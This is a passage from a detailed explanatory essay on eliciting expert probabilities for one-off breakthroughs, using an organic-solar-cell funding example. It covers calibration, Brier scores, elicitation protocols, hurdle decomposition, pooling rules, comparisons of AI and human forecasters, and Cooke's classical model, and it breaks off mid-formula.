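# Expert estimates of the odds of one-off technical breakthroughs, including in AI research

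## What does it mean to give odds for something that has never happened?

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain experts' judgements as explicit probabilities or probability ranges. Researchers developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for decisions about extreme events. One early study, from 1972, examined seeding hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Funders and governments have since applied the method to research in energy, medicine and, more recently, AI, because they often have to spend money in the hope of a breakthrough. A breakthrough here is a defined technical result that nobody has achieved and that may never come.

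A public agency with a fixed budget for solar research can fund purely organic solar cells or a rival "third-generation" design. Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues give this choice as an example of where elicitation helps in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*. Suppose the organic cells are worth backing only if they reach a certain cost by 2035. The programme will run once and either hit the target or miss it, and the agency has no record of earlier organic-cell programmes from which to count successes. An engineer who knows the field puts the odds at 15%. Before the agency can use that figure, it has to know what kind of statement it is.

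One interpretation defines a probability as a frequency, the share of cases in some class in which the event happened. This works for dice and car insurance, but it doesn't work for single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 whether or not the coin is fair. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person, and by his standard the engineer's 15% is also meaningless.

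The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, or how confident a particular person is given what she knows. A belief can be about a single event, so no series of repetitions is necessary. Elicitation rests on this reading. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk drawing on his own studies of climate and energy, Granger Morgan adds that such beliefs are subjective but not arbitrary. They must obey the laws of probability, and they should converge on the frequency when there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. Some philosophers defend another view, that probability is a physical tendency in the set-up itself. Even if a research programme has such a tendency, nobody can observe it directly, so the agency still gets somebody's belief about it.

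A bet puts a number on a belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. For the engineer, 15% means that 15 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the organic cells reach their target, even if she never places the bet.

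Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. If she also prices a ticket on failure at 75 cents, anyone can buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and a person can avoid it only by following the laws of probability, which here means pricing failure at 85 cents. Consistency is a weak test, though, because a colleague who prices success at 90 cents and failure at 10 also passes. An expert can also have a reason to name a price that doesn't reflect her belief, for example if her own laboratory stands to receive the grant.

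### The objection from ignorance

Critics reply that a number may express no knowledge at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the worry with a climate example. If someone's degree of belief in more than four degrees of warming by 2080 is 0.75, why is it not 0.75001?

An old puzzle shows that the odds people give when they have no information can depend on which quantity they consider. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and a person who knows nothing else must estimate the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot. Spreading belief evenly over side lengths gives 1/2, over face areas 1/4, and over volumes 1/8. An expert with no real information about solar cells is in the same position, and her answer will depend on whether the survey organisers ask about cost or efficiency.

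The second puzzle is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue and yellow in an unknown mix. One third is a sensible probability for red and, for lack of better information, for blue. But the figure for red comes from a count, while the true share of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The engineer's 15% might be based on solid evidence, like the figure for red, or chosen for lack of it, like the figure for blue, and the number alone does not show which.

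An expert could give a range, such as 5% to 30%, instead of a single number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows bounds on a probability as well as a single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who went further and held that a clear-headed person may sometimes rationally decline to make any definite probability judgement.

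The agency, however, still has to spend its budget. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts may fear that numbers convey too much precision, but decision makers have to guess if they aren't told how strong the evidence is. Using words instead of numbers is no safer. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers to such words, the lowest probability that a member would still call "likely" varied across the group by a factor of about ten thousand. So although the objection is a good reason not to treat 15% as a measurement, it is a poor reason to prefer "unlikely". It also doesn't settle whether the person answering knows anything that bears on the outcome.

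### When asking is worthwhile

The first condition for using expert elicitation, according to Morgan (2014) in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, is that there are people whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction. In his talk, he warns that people know a great deal about many topics without being able to forecast them, and that doubts should grow as the answer depends less on natural science and well-tested models and more on how individuals and societies behave. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2016) reports that experts' advantage grew on some questions, such as whether Iran would get a nuclear weapon before 2022, and vanished on others, such as whether there would be a nuclear war before 2022.

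The second condition is that even the best available research, on which elicitation should build, will leave organisers knowing too little to support a decision in time. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* explicitly rejects elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the science. If a six-month laboratory test would show whether organic cells survive in sunlight, and the agency can wait that long, it should pay for the test.

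Breakthroughs usually meet the second condition easily. Bistline argues in *Energy technology expert elicitations* (2014) that breakthroughs are fundamentally unique, so planners often cannot extrapolate past trends or use historical frequencies, and asking specialists is one of the few options left. Morgan and Max Henrion wrote in a 1990 book that expert judgements may be badly flawed but are often "the only game in town", as quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

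The first condition is much harder to establish. The best evidence that someone can predict breakthroughs would be a record of predicting similar ones, and such records tend not to exist. Whether a programme succeeds also depends partly on managers, budgets and rival groups, so the question lies partly outside natural science, the field where Morgan is most confident that expertise counts.

### Odds, ranges and dates

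However organisers phrase a question about a technology, everyone should be able to agree on the answer when the time comes. Decision analysts call this the clarity test. "Will organic solar cells succeed?" fails it because success is undefined. A version that might pass is "Will organic solar cells reach a stated cost per unit of electricity, under stated conditions, by the end of 2035?"

Let C(t) stand for the lowest cost that anybody has achieved by year t.

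- **The odds of a yes/no result.** The organisers fix both the target and the year, and the expert supplies the probability that C(2035) is at or below the target.
- **A range for a quantity.** The organisers fix the year and some probabilities, commonly 10%, 50% and 90%, and the expert supplies the costs that go with them. If her 10% figure is four cents, she sees one chance in ten that the cost will be four cents or less.
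- **A date.** The organisers fix the target and a probability, often 50%, and the expert supplies the year by which the chance of success reaches that level.

Of the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues list, 46% collected only ranges from experts, 36% only odds and 18% both. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan illustrates this with a colleague who estimates his drive to the airport in normal traffic and gives 45 minutes as the maximum. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss his flight, and raises the maximum to 65. When experts are asked for odds, the target the organisers chose can pull their thinking towards it.

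Dates are the most likely to mislead when the question is about a breakthrough, because the breakthrough may never happen. An expert who gives organic cells a 40% chance of ever reaching the target cannot name a year by which success is 50% likely. If the organisers ask her only when it will happen, they assume that it will, and her answer covers only the cases in which it does.

### Comparing odds with outcomes

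A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. A man's estimated chance of living to 80 depends on whether we count him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the statistics don't determine which class is right. For organic solar cells, the reference class might be all solar research programmes, all attempts to commercialise a new material, or something narrower with hardly any members.

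Another way to check forecasters is to compare their forecasts with outcomes, at least when they have made many forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated but unable to discriminate. Suppose 20 of 100 research projects succeed. Anna gives every project 20%, so she is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a funder choose among them. Ben gives 10% to fifty projects, of which five succeed, and 30% to the other fifty, of which fifteen succeed. He is just as well calibrated as Anna, and a funder who backs only the projects he rated at 30% gets three quarters of the successes with half the grants. If Ben had said 20% and 60% instead,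 his ranking would be just as useful, but the funder would expect 40 of the 100 projects to succeed when only 20 do.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average, across forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome.

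Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. This holds only on average, so a single event can reward the worse forecaster. Among events that happen one time in ten, a person who says 10% averages 0.09 and a person who says 40% averages 0.18, but when the event does happen, the person who said 40% gets a much better score.

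The Brier score also has critics. Anna's score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.15, a tiny gap for a large difference in usefulness. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, from Resources, reports a related complaint from users of the classical model, a method that tests experts on about ten questions from their own field with known answers. They object that the Brier score mixes up statistical accuracy and informativeness.

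### What structure adds

A structured elicitation involves more than asking a specialist what she thinks. Whatever the method, EFSA requires the organisers to define the question well, choose people with suitable expertise, review the evidence, guard against psychological biases such as overconfidence, and record the experts' reasoning. With that record, an outsider can see whether an estimate of 15% came from test data or was a guess.

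Official bodies use the method widely. Bistline reports that the US Department of Energy's efficiency and renewables office ran elicitations on 40 technologies to help manage its research portfolio. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the classical model has been applied to food-borne disease, for the World Health Organization, and to ice sheets, and that it was key in supporting decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

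The wide use of expert estimates does not prove that they are accurate. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander point out that people have more confidence in a safety analysis when it uses experts, uses several of them or applies a formal technique, and they question whether that confidence is deserved. In health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the choices of method and found that almost all the recommendations about them had little empirical evidence behind them. It still settled on a set of reference methods, which favour people who know the subject over people trained in probability and statistics.

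## How is a structured elicitation carried out?

An agency that wants odds on organic solar cells needs people to write the questions, run the sessions and analyse the answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, divide this work among a decision maker, an analyst, a facilitator who manages the experts and their discussions, and at least one specialist who helps to word the questions but doesn't answer them. One person can fill several roles, but ideally the analyst and the facilitator have no stake in the decision. The team follows a plan fixed in advance, called a protocol. The main protocols share most of their preparation but differ once the experts start giving numbers.

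### Defining success

The team starts with the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the breakthrough has happened. To pass the clarity test, the rules for organic cells must specify how to calculate the cost of electricity, how large the installation must be and whose figures count. Otherwise, experts might disagree about whether a thumbnail-sized cell that sets a laboratory record counts as a success.

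Even a simple-looking question needs a lot of detail. In 2012 Bistline asked four experts how efficient the best gas-fired power plant would be in 2025. The plant had to be scalable to 500 megawatts, comply with the US Clean Air Act and cost no more than $1,000 per kilowatt to build. He left the design open so that an expert could include a plant unlike any in common use, such as one that joins a turbine to a fuel cell.

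The team also has to find out what the experts are assuming. Bistline discusses a survey in which experts expected nuclear reactors to cost more in 2030 than they did when the survey was done. Nobody could tell from the answers whether the experts were assuming lost know-how, more expensive materials or stricter regulation.

Experts should get questions they are equipped to answer. Bistline asked his engineers about efficiency rather than cost, because cost depends on commodity prices, manufacturing methods and economies of scale, which a turbine designer may know little about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes another way to handle this problem, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, and analysts use the record of other technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost decline.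 This method has proved more reliable than asking experts for costs directly.

Before the real sessions, the team tests the questions on a specialist who is not on the panel. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the standard steps.

### Choosing experts and preparing the evidence

Current advice for all the main protocols is to use four to ten experts and recruit a few extra in case some drop out. The experts should have different backgrounds and kinds of employer. Reputation is a poor way to choose them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) found in *Expert Status and Performance* that experts agree about who among them is best, but that these rankings do little to predict who answers questions well.

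The team then compiles an evidence file so that everyone starts from the same facts. Graziadio and Wilson (2020) describe one in unusual detail in *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*. They wanted to know whether a new home urine test would help people with a chronic lung disease recognise a flare-up. Their file contained published studies, the company's test data and figures from national databases. The panel's two experts added a local audit, and one of them, a family doctor, supplied numbers from his or her own practice.

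If the technology doesn't exist yet, the file also has to describe it. Otherwise, two experts who disagree may be picturing different machines. For *Expert assessments of the cost of light water small modular reactors*, Abdulla, Azevedo and Morgan (2013) wrote detailed technical descriptions of two reactor designs before interviewing anyone about cost.

### Training, and the biases it is meant to reduce

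Few engineers state probabilities as part of their job, so most protocols include some training, which usually covers the procedure, practice questions and common biases.

**Overconfidence** means being surprised more often than one's own probabilities imply. If an expert gives 10th and 90th percentile estimates for many quantities, the true value should fall outside her range about one time in five. In Bistline's warm-up exercises, it fell outside the range more than twice that often for three of the four experts. When the question is whether a breakthrough will happen, an overconfident expert gives odds too close to 0 or 100%.

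People remain overconfident even when they know about the problem, so the usual countermeasure is practice with feedback. Someone who answers a few hundred questions might learn that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure, and can adjust. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a training webinar at which two participants began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions, but this is only an anecdote. Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, the project's research showed that training and practice can greatly improve forecasts. However, its forecasters worked on hundreds of geopolitical questions and could learn from their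 mistakes, an opportunity that an engineer judging a target for 2035 does not have. Hanea and colleagues know of no formal evidence that training and feedback work for structured elicitation, apart from some studies of undergraduates.

**Anchoring** means staying too close to an initial number, which may be the expert's own first guess, a figure in the evidence file or the organisers' chosen target. The standard countermeasure is to ask for the extremes before the best estimate, as Graziadio and Wilson did. For a breakthrough, the facilitator might ask what would justify odds as low as 5%, then what would justify 30%, before asking for the expert's best estimate.

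Bounds on the probability of a one-off event have no agreed meaning, so Hanea and colleagues recommend using them to prompt the expert to think, and using only the best estimate in calculations. They say the idea that bounds improve the best estimate is sensible but has not been tested enough. Bistline's experts recognised their own anchoring bias, telling him afterwards that without his intervention they would have picked an anchor and extrapolated from it. Nobody has yet checked whether his intervention improved their answers.

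**Motivational bias** arises when an expert has a stake in the answer. The stake can be a grant or just hope. A chemist who has spent twenty years on organic cells may overrate them even if she has nothing to gain. *Past speculations of the future* reports an analysis of large technology surveys in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves slightly less knowledgeable. They may have been biased, or they may have known about promising results the others had missed.

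Organisers try to reduce bias by limiting conflicts of interest, recruiting from rival institutions and making experts give reasons. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence that they correct the odds. Hanea and colleagues list "Does de-biasing work?" among the field's open questions.

### The interview

In the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) protocol, one interviewer has a long conversation with one expert. Bistline used a version of it in his gas turbine study, in sessions that averaged about three hours. He began by explaining how he would use the results. He and the expert then agreed on the exact definition of the quantity and discussed the field's past and future at length. This second stage is often the longest before the actual estimates. Next, he asked warm-up questions, first about unrelated almanac facts and then about turbines.

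He waited until the fourth stage to ask for the numbers he wanted. He asked for the highest and lowest credible efficiency, then had the expert invent a plausible explanation for a value outside that range. If the explanation is convincing, the range is too narrow. Next he named particular efficiencies and asked how likely the true value was to fall below each one. To check for consistency, he also named probabilities and asked for the corresponding efficiencies. In the last stage he plotted the answers on the spot so that the expert could see whether the curve matched their beliefs.

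An interviewer can catch mistakes that would go unnoticed on a form. One of Bistline's experts had misunderstood what a cumulative probability was, and this became clear only because the expert's answers conflicted. Another thought of injecting high-pressure water into the combustor only after Bistline had reframed the question three ways. The expert then raised the efficiency estimate. An overlooked route like this might be the main reason to expect a breakthrough.

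Interviews are expensive, though, and many teams use mail or online surveys instead. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, measured what difference this makes. They pooled 16 elicitations on the cost of five energy technologies in 2030 and calculated the width of each expert's range as

(90% figure − 10% figure) ÷ 50% figure.

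An expert whose three figures are 4, 6 and 9 cents has a width of (9 − 4)/6, or about 0.83. After allowing for the technology, the expert's background and the assumed level of research funding, ranges given in person were 33% wider on average. Most of the extra width was at the low-cost end, because experts who spoke to an interviewer gave lower 10% figures and so saw a greater chance of a breakthrough. This effect was statistically clear for solar, nuclear and biofuels, but not for bioelectricity or carbon capture.

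The width of the ranges also varied with the experts' backgrounds. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and European experts gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans, although most of the European difference came from biofuels. An agency that interviews only company engineers may therefore get a more confident answer than one that interviews only professors, even if both ask the same question.

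These experts were not randomly assigned to interviews or surveys, and Nemet and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to spend hours on an interview may already be more inclined to consider several technical routes. A wider range is also not necessarily more accurate. Still, experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so the result is a fair argument for paying for interviews for major decisions.

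Ranges can also be too narrow because technical experts think only about the technology. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure that combines the judgements of technical experts with those of people who know about technology adoption and public policy, over repeated rounds. For organic cells, a policy specialist might point out that a tariff on rival panels is about to expire, and the engineer could then reconsider her estimate. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This is encouraging evidence for the briefings, but the pilot did not test whether the full procedure makes forecasts more accurate.

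### Splitting a breakthrough into hurdles

An expert who estimates the odds of a breakthrough in one go has to weigh several hurdles at once. It can be easier to list the hurdles and judge each separately. Regan and Holtzman (1992), in *R&D Analyst*, describe commercial software that guides research managers through this process. The user lists the project's tasks, specifies whether all of them or only one must succeed, and breaks each task into hurdles that the right specialist can judge.

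For organic cells, the breakdown might look like this:

| Hurdle | Odds, given that the cells have cleared the earlier hurdles | Odds of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory cell reaches the required efficiency | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The cell survives long enough in sunlight | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| A factory can print it in large sheets | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| The panels reach the cost target by 2035 | 0.6 | 0.168 |

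The odds of clearing all four hurdles are 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168, or about 17%. The programme will probably fail, even though it has at least an even chance of clearing each hurdle. The result is close to the 15% the engineer gave when asked directly. If it had been 40%, the facilitator would have asked her to work out which of the two estimates she no longer believed.

Small errors in the estimates for each hurdle add up quickly. The correct overall probability is 30% if the expert is ten percentage points too pessimistic about every hurdle, and 8% if she is ten points too optimistic.

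The calculation also goes wrong if the team treats dependent hurdles as independent. Each figure in the table assumes that the cells have already cleared the earlier hurdles. Suppose the team instead asks one expert about survival in sunlight and another about printing, without telling either about the other hurdle, and both say 50%. Multiplying the two gives 25%. But both results may depend on which material the chemists end up with. Say there is an even chance of a good material, which gives each hurdle odds of 90%, or a poor one, which gives each 10%. Each hurdle on its own still has odds of 50%, but the odds of clearing both are

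0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

If the material that lasts longest is the hardest to print, multiplying the separate estimates instead overstates the odds of success. If any material the chemists find has a 90% chance of clearing one hurdle and a 10% chance of clearing the other, its chance of clearing both is only 9%. To avoid this, the team can tell the printing expert to assume that the cells survive in sunlight, and describe the material that made this possible.

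Graziadio and Wilson asked for most of their probabilities in this conditional form. Splitting up the problem also helped them find the right people to ask. Their two experts were not comfortable judging how often hospitals would admit patients, so Graziadio and Wilson put those questions to two hospital consultants.

A breakdown can also leave out routes to success. The 17% covers only one route to the target. If another material has a 10% chance of reaching it when the first route fails, the total rises to 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.10, or about 25%. Regan and Holtzman's software can represent rival approaches as parallel tasks of which only one has to succeed, but people still have to identify those approaches. It therefore makes sense to ask experts more than once how else a team might reach the target.

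The list of obstacles may also be incomplete. In an example from Regan and Holtzman, a task that clears every listed obstacle still has only an 85% chance of success. Applying the same 85% to the estimate for organic cells would lower it from 17% to 14%.

### Feedback and revision

When experts are interviewed one-to-one, a chemist, for example, never hears what a printing specialist knows. Letting experts share their knowledge solves this, but a senior or forceful member may then sway the rest. The main protocols all try to limit this influence by having experts give their first judgements privately, but they differ in what the experts do next.

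In a Delphi study, usually run remotely, each expert answers alone, receives a summary of the group's answers and then answers again. The experts have no other contact, so rank and eloquence have little influence. Traditionally the rounds continue until the group agrees, but Soares and colleagues report that organisers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. EFSA's version, designed for probabilities, avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds and combining the final answers mathematically. In one application, three melanoma experts estimated how often a patient's cancer would spread in particular ways. They saw one another's anonymous judgements and reasons before the second and final round. *Past speculations of the future* cites research suggesting that several rounds can improve accuracy. However, the experts cannot question one another about doubtful claims.

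In the Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, experts first answer privately, then discuss their differences with a facilitator and settle on a single set of probabilities for the group. They don't all have to change their minds, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Graziadio and Wilson's experts resolved their disagreements this way. The method suits problems where each expert knows a different part of the evidence. However, it needs an experienced facilitator, and Soares and colleagues warn that striving for consensus can make the final range artificially narrow.

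In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts answer privately, discuss their reasons, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts do not need to reach a consensus. The team can later compare the two sets of answers to check whether the discussion helped. Cooke's classical model instead uses the first answers and weights the experts by their scores on test questions.

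Some evidence favours discussion. In a few IDEA data sets, experts stuck closely to their first answers and moved only when they heard a good reason. In experiments, discussion usually improved the group's judgement. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that debated their forecasts did better than people working alone. For SHELF, Hanea and colleagues cite a single study with three experts, in which the group's answer was better than any individual's first estimate. They know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol is best.

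For now, the choice of method depends on the problem. Soares and colleagues suggest that consensus methods may suit subjects about which little is known, because experts can learn from one another. They suggest avoiding consensus when the purpose is to decide on further research, because it can hide how much the experts disagree. An agency considering a breakthrough is usually in both situations, so IDEA is a reasonable default. It lets the experts pool what they know, and the agency can still see where they differ.

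### Keeping a record

The final report should contain the exact questions, the evidence file, how the team chose the experts, the experts' interests, each person's answers and reasons, and the method of combining the answers. Many reports omit much of this. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses new treatments for the British health service. In 23 of them, the company had used some form of expert elicitation, which supplied a total of 173 figures in the companies' models. Only four submissions gave specific details of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

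In a research programme that runs for years, the record can also be used to update the estimate. Suppose that by 2029 the organic cells have reached the required efficiency and survived their sunlight tests. An agency that kept only the overall figure of 17% would have to start the elicitation again. With the full breakdown, it could multiply the probabilities for the two remaining steps, 0.5 and 0.6, to get a 30% chance of success, and ask the same experts whether anything they have learned since would change those two numbers.

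## Who should be asked, and how are conflicting answers combined?

The chemists who best understand why organic solar cells fail are often the people who would do the funded research. An agency worried about this conflict of interest can also ask outsiders with a record of accurate forecasts, or a language model.

### Specialists, generalists and language models

Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project chose the top 2% of more than 3,000 people, according to Resources. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This shows real skill, but over a much shorter period than a forecast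 for 2035 requires. A generalist may also need specialists to explain that the most durable material is the hardest to print.

Language models have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question, roughly meaning they gave 22% more probability to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead in summer 2026 at 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, though the top four individual forecasters were still people. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time.

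The benchmark ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked higher than the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the Institute also lists the old baseline among its caveats.

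A more serious worry for breakthroughs is that forecasts may copy market prices. On the platform questions, entrants could see the current market price, and Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* tested 527 ForecastBench entrants against those prices and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. The superforecasters' median came close but did not beat it either. Most research programmes have no market, so an agency's model would have no price to copy.

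Models are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Their long-range forecasts remain untested, so nobody knows how accurate they would be on a solar target for 2035. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which a funder needs to learn what a larger budget would change. Both models and the best human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself.

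For now, a model is probably most useful to the panel as a researcher. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that models sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning. An agency could have a model help with the evidence file and record the model's odds separately, while specialists judge the hurdles and a few generalists question the specialists' reasons. Adding more models does not guarantee accuracy. In Wilson's results, a team of the ten best AI systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

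### Four ways to combine probabilities

Suppose three panel members give the organic cells odds of 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 20%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the three answers of 1%, 10% and 50% become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 0.104, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.104/1.104, or about 9%.

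The fourth method, extremising, pushes an average further from 50%. One version raises the combined odds to a power greater than one. For example, a power of 1.5 turns odds of 0.104 into odds of 0.034, a probability of about 3%.

| Rule | Answers of 1%, 10% and 50% | If the lowest answer were 0.1% | If the highest answer were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
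| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 5% | 18% |
| Geometric mean, extremised | 3% | 1% | 9% |

If the programme costs $15 million and success would be worth $100 million, it is worth funding at odds above 15%. An agency will fund it if it uses the mean of the experts' answers, but not if it uses the median or the geometric mean. The agency should therefore choose how to combine the answers before it sees them.

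The table also shows how much the sceptic influences the result under each rule. When she lowers her estimate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, the geometric mean falls by half, and the median stays the same. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others thought, and the median would still be unchanged.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule for combining estimates depends on why the experts disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when each probability describes a different possible case and only one is real. If the three experts are picturing three different materials, and the chemists are equally likely to end up with any of them, the overall chance of success is the average of the three estimates, 20%.

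Averaging goes wrong when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen it land heads once, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. That is also the right combined answer if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, someone who knew of both would say 3/4, but every kind of average still gives 2/3. Extremising, which moves the average further from 1/2, is meant to correct this.

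*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one mathematical model of how experts share information, that making an average forecast slightly more extreme is more likely to improve it than to harm it. *Support for geometric pooling* argues on philosophical grounds that the geometric mean fits better than the arithmetic mean with how a rational person would learn from other people's opinions.

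*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules for combining forecasts on three sets of real forecasts. One set covered whether 25 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two covered hundreds of geopolitical events. An extremised mean was among the best rules on all three sets, and the plain mean was among the worst. The differences were small, though, with Brier scores on the geopolitical forecasts ranging from 0.09 to 0.10 in one set and from 0.06 to 0.08 in the other. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the amount of extremising on questions whose answers they already knew, which an agency cannot do for a breakthrough.

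They add that extremising helps when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of their questions. That condition is a weak safeguard for breakthroughs. Almost every estimate will be below 50%, so extremising will push it towards zero, which does the most harm in the rare cases that succeed, the ones the agency most wants to find.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that the average forecast should be pushed away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means that the forecasters have seen signs of rain. The combined forecast should therefore be higher than 30%, whereas pushing away from 50% would lower it.

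Suppose that 5% of programmes like the organic-cell one succeed. The geometric mean of 9% is above that base rate, so extremising it away from 5% with a power of 1.5 raises it to 13%. Extremising it away from 50% with the same power lowered it to 3%. If nobody can agree on a base rate, the agency cannot know whether to raise or lower the estimate, and it is safer not to extremise at all.

### Cooke's classical model

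All these rules treat the experts as equals. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For example, solar chemists might estimate how much power a particular cell still produced after 1,000 hours of light, in a test whose results are not yet public. Experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each seed question and each question of real interest.

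**Statistical accuracy.** The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer should fall in the lowest interval 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ones 45% of the time and in the highest 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed on N seed questions s₁ to s₄. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* measures the mismatch as

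2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where an empty interval adds nothing. The score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would show at least this much mismatch by chance. Analysts get it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Say Clara and David each answer ten seed questions. For Clara, one true value falls below her range, four fall in each middle interval and one falls above. Her mismatch is 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. For David, three true values fall below his range, two fall in the lower middle interval, three fall in the upper middle interval and two fall above. Half of them are outside a range that should hold 90%, so his mismatch is 10.6 and his score is 0.014.

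**Information.** This score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it a little at both ends. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range covered by an expert's four intervals, the information score for one question is

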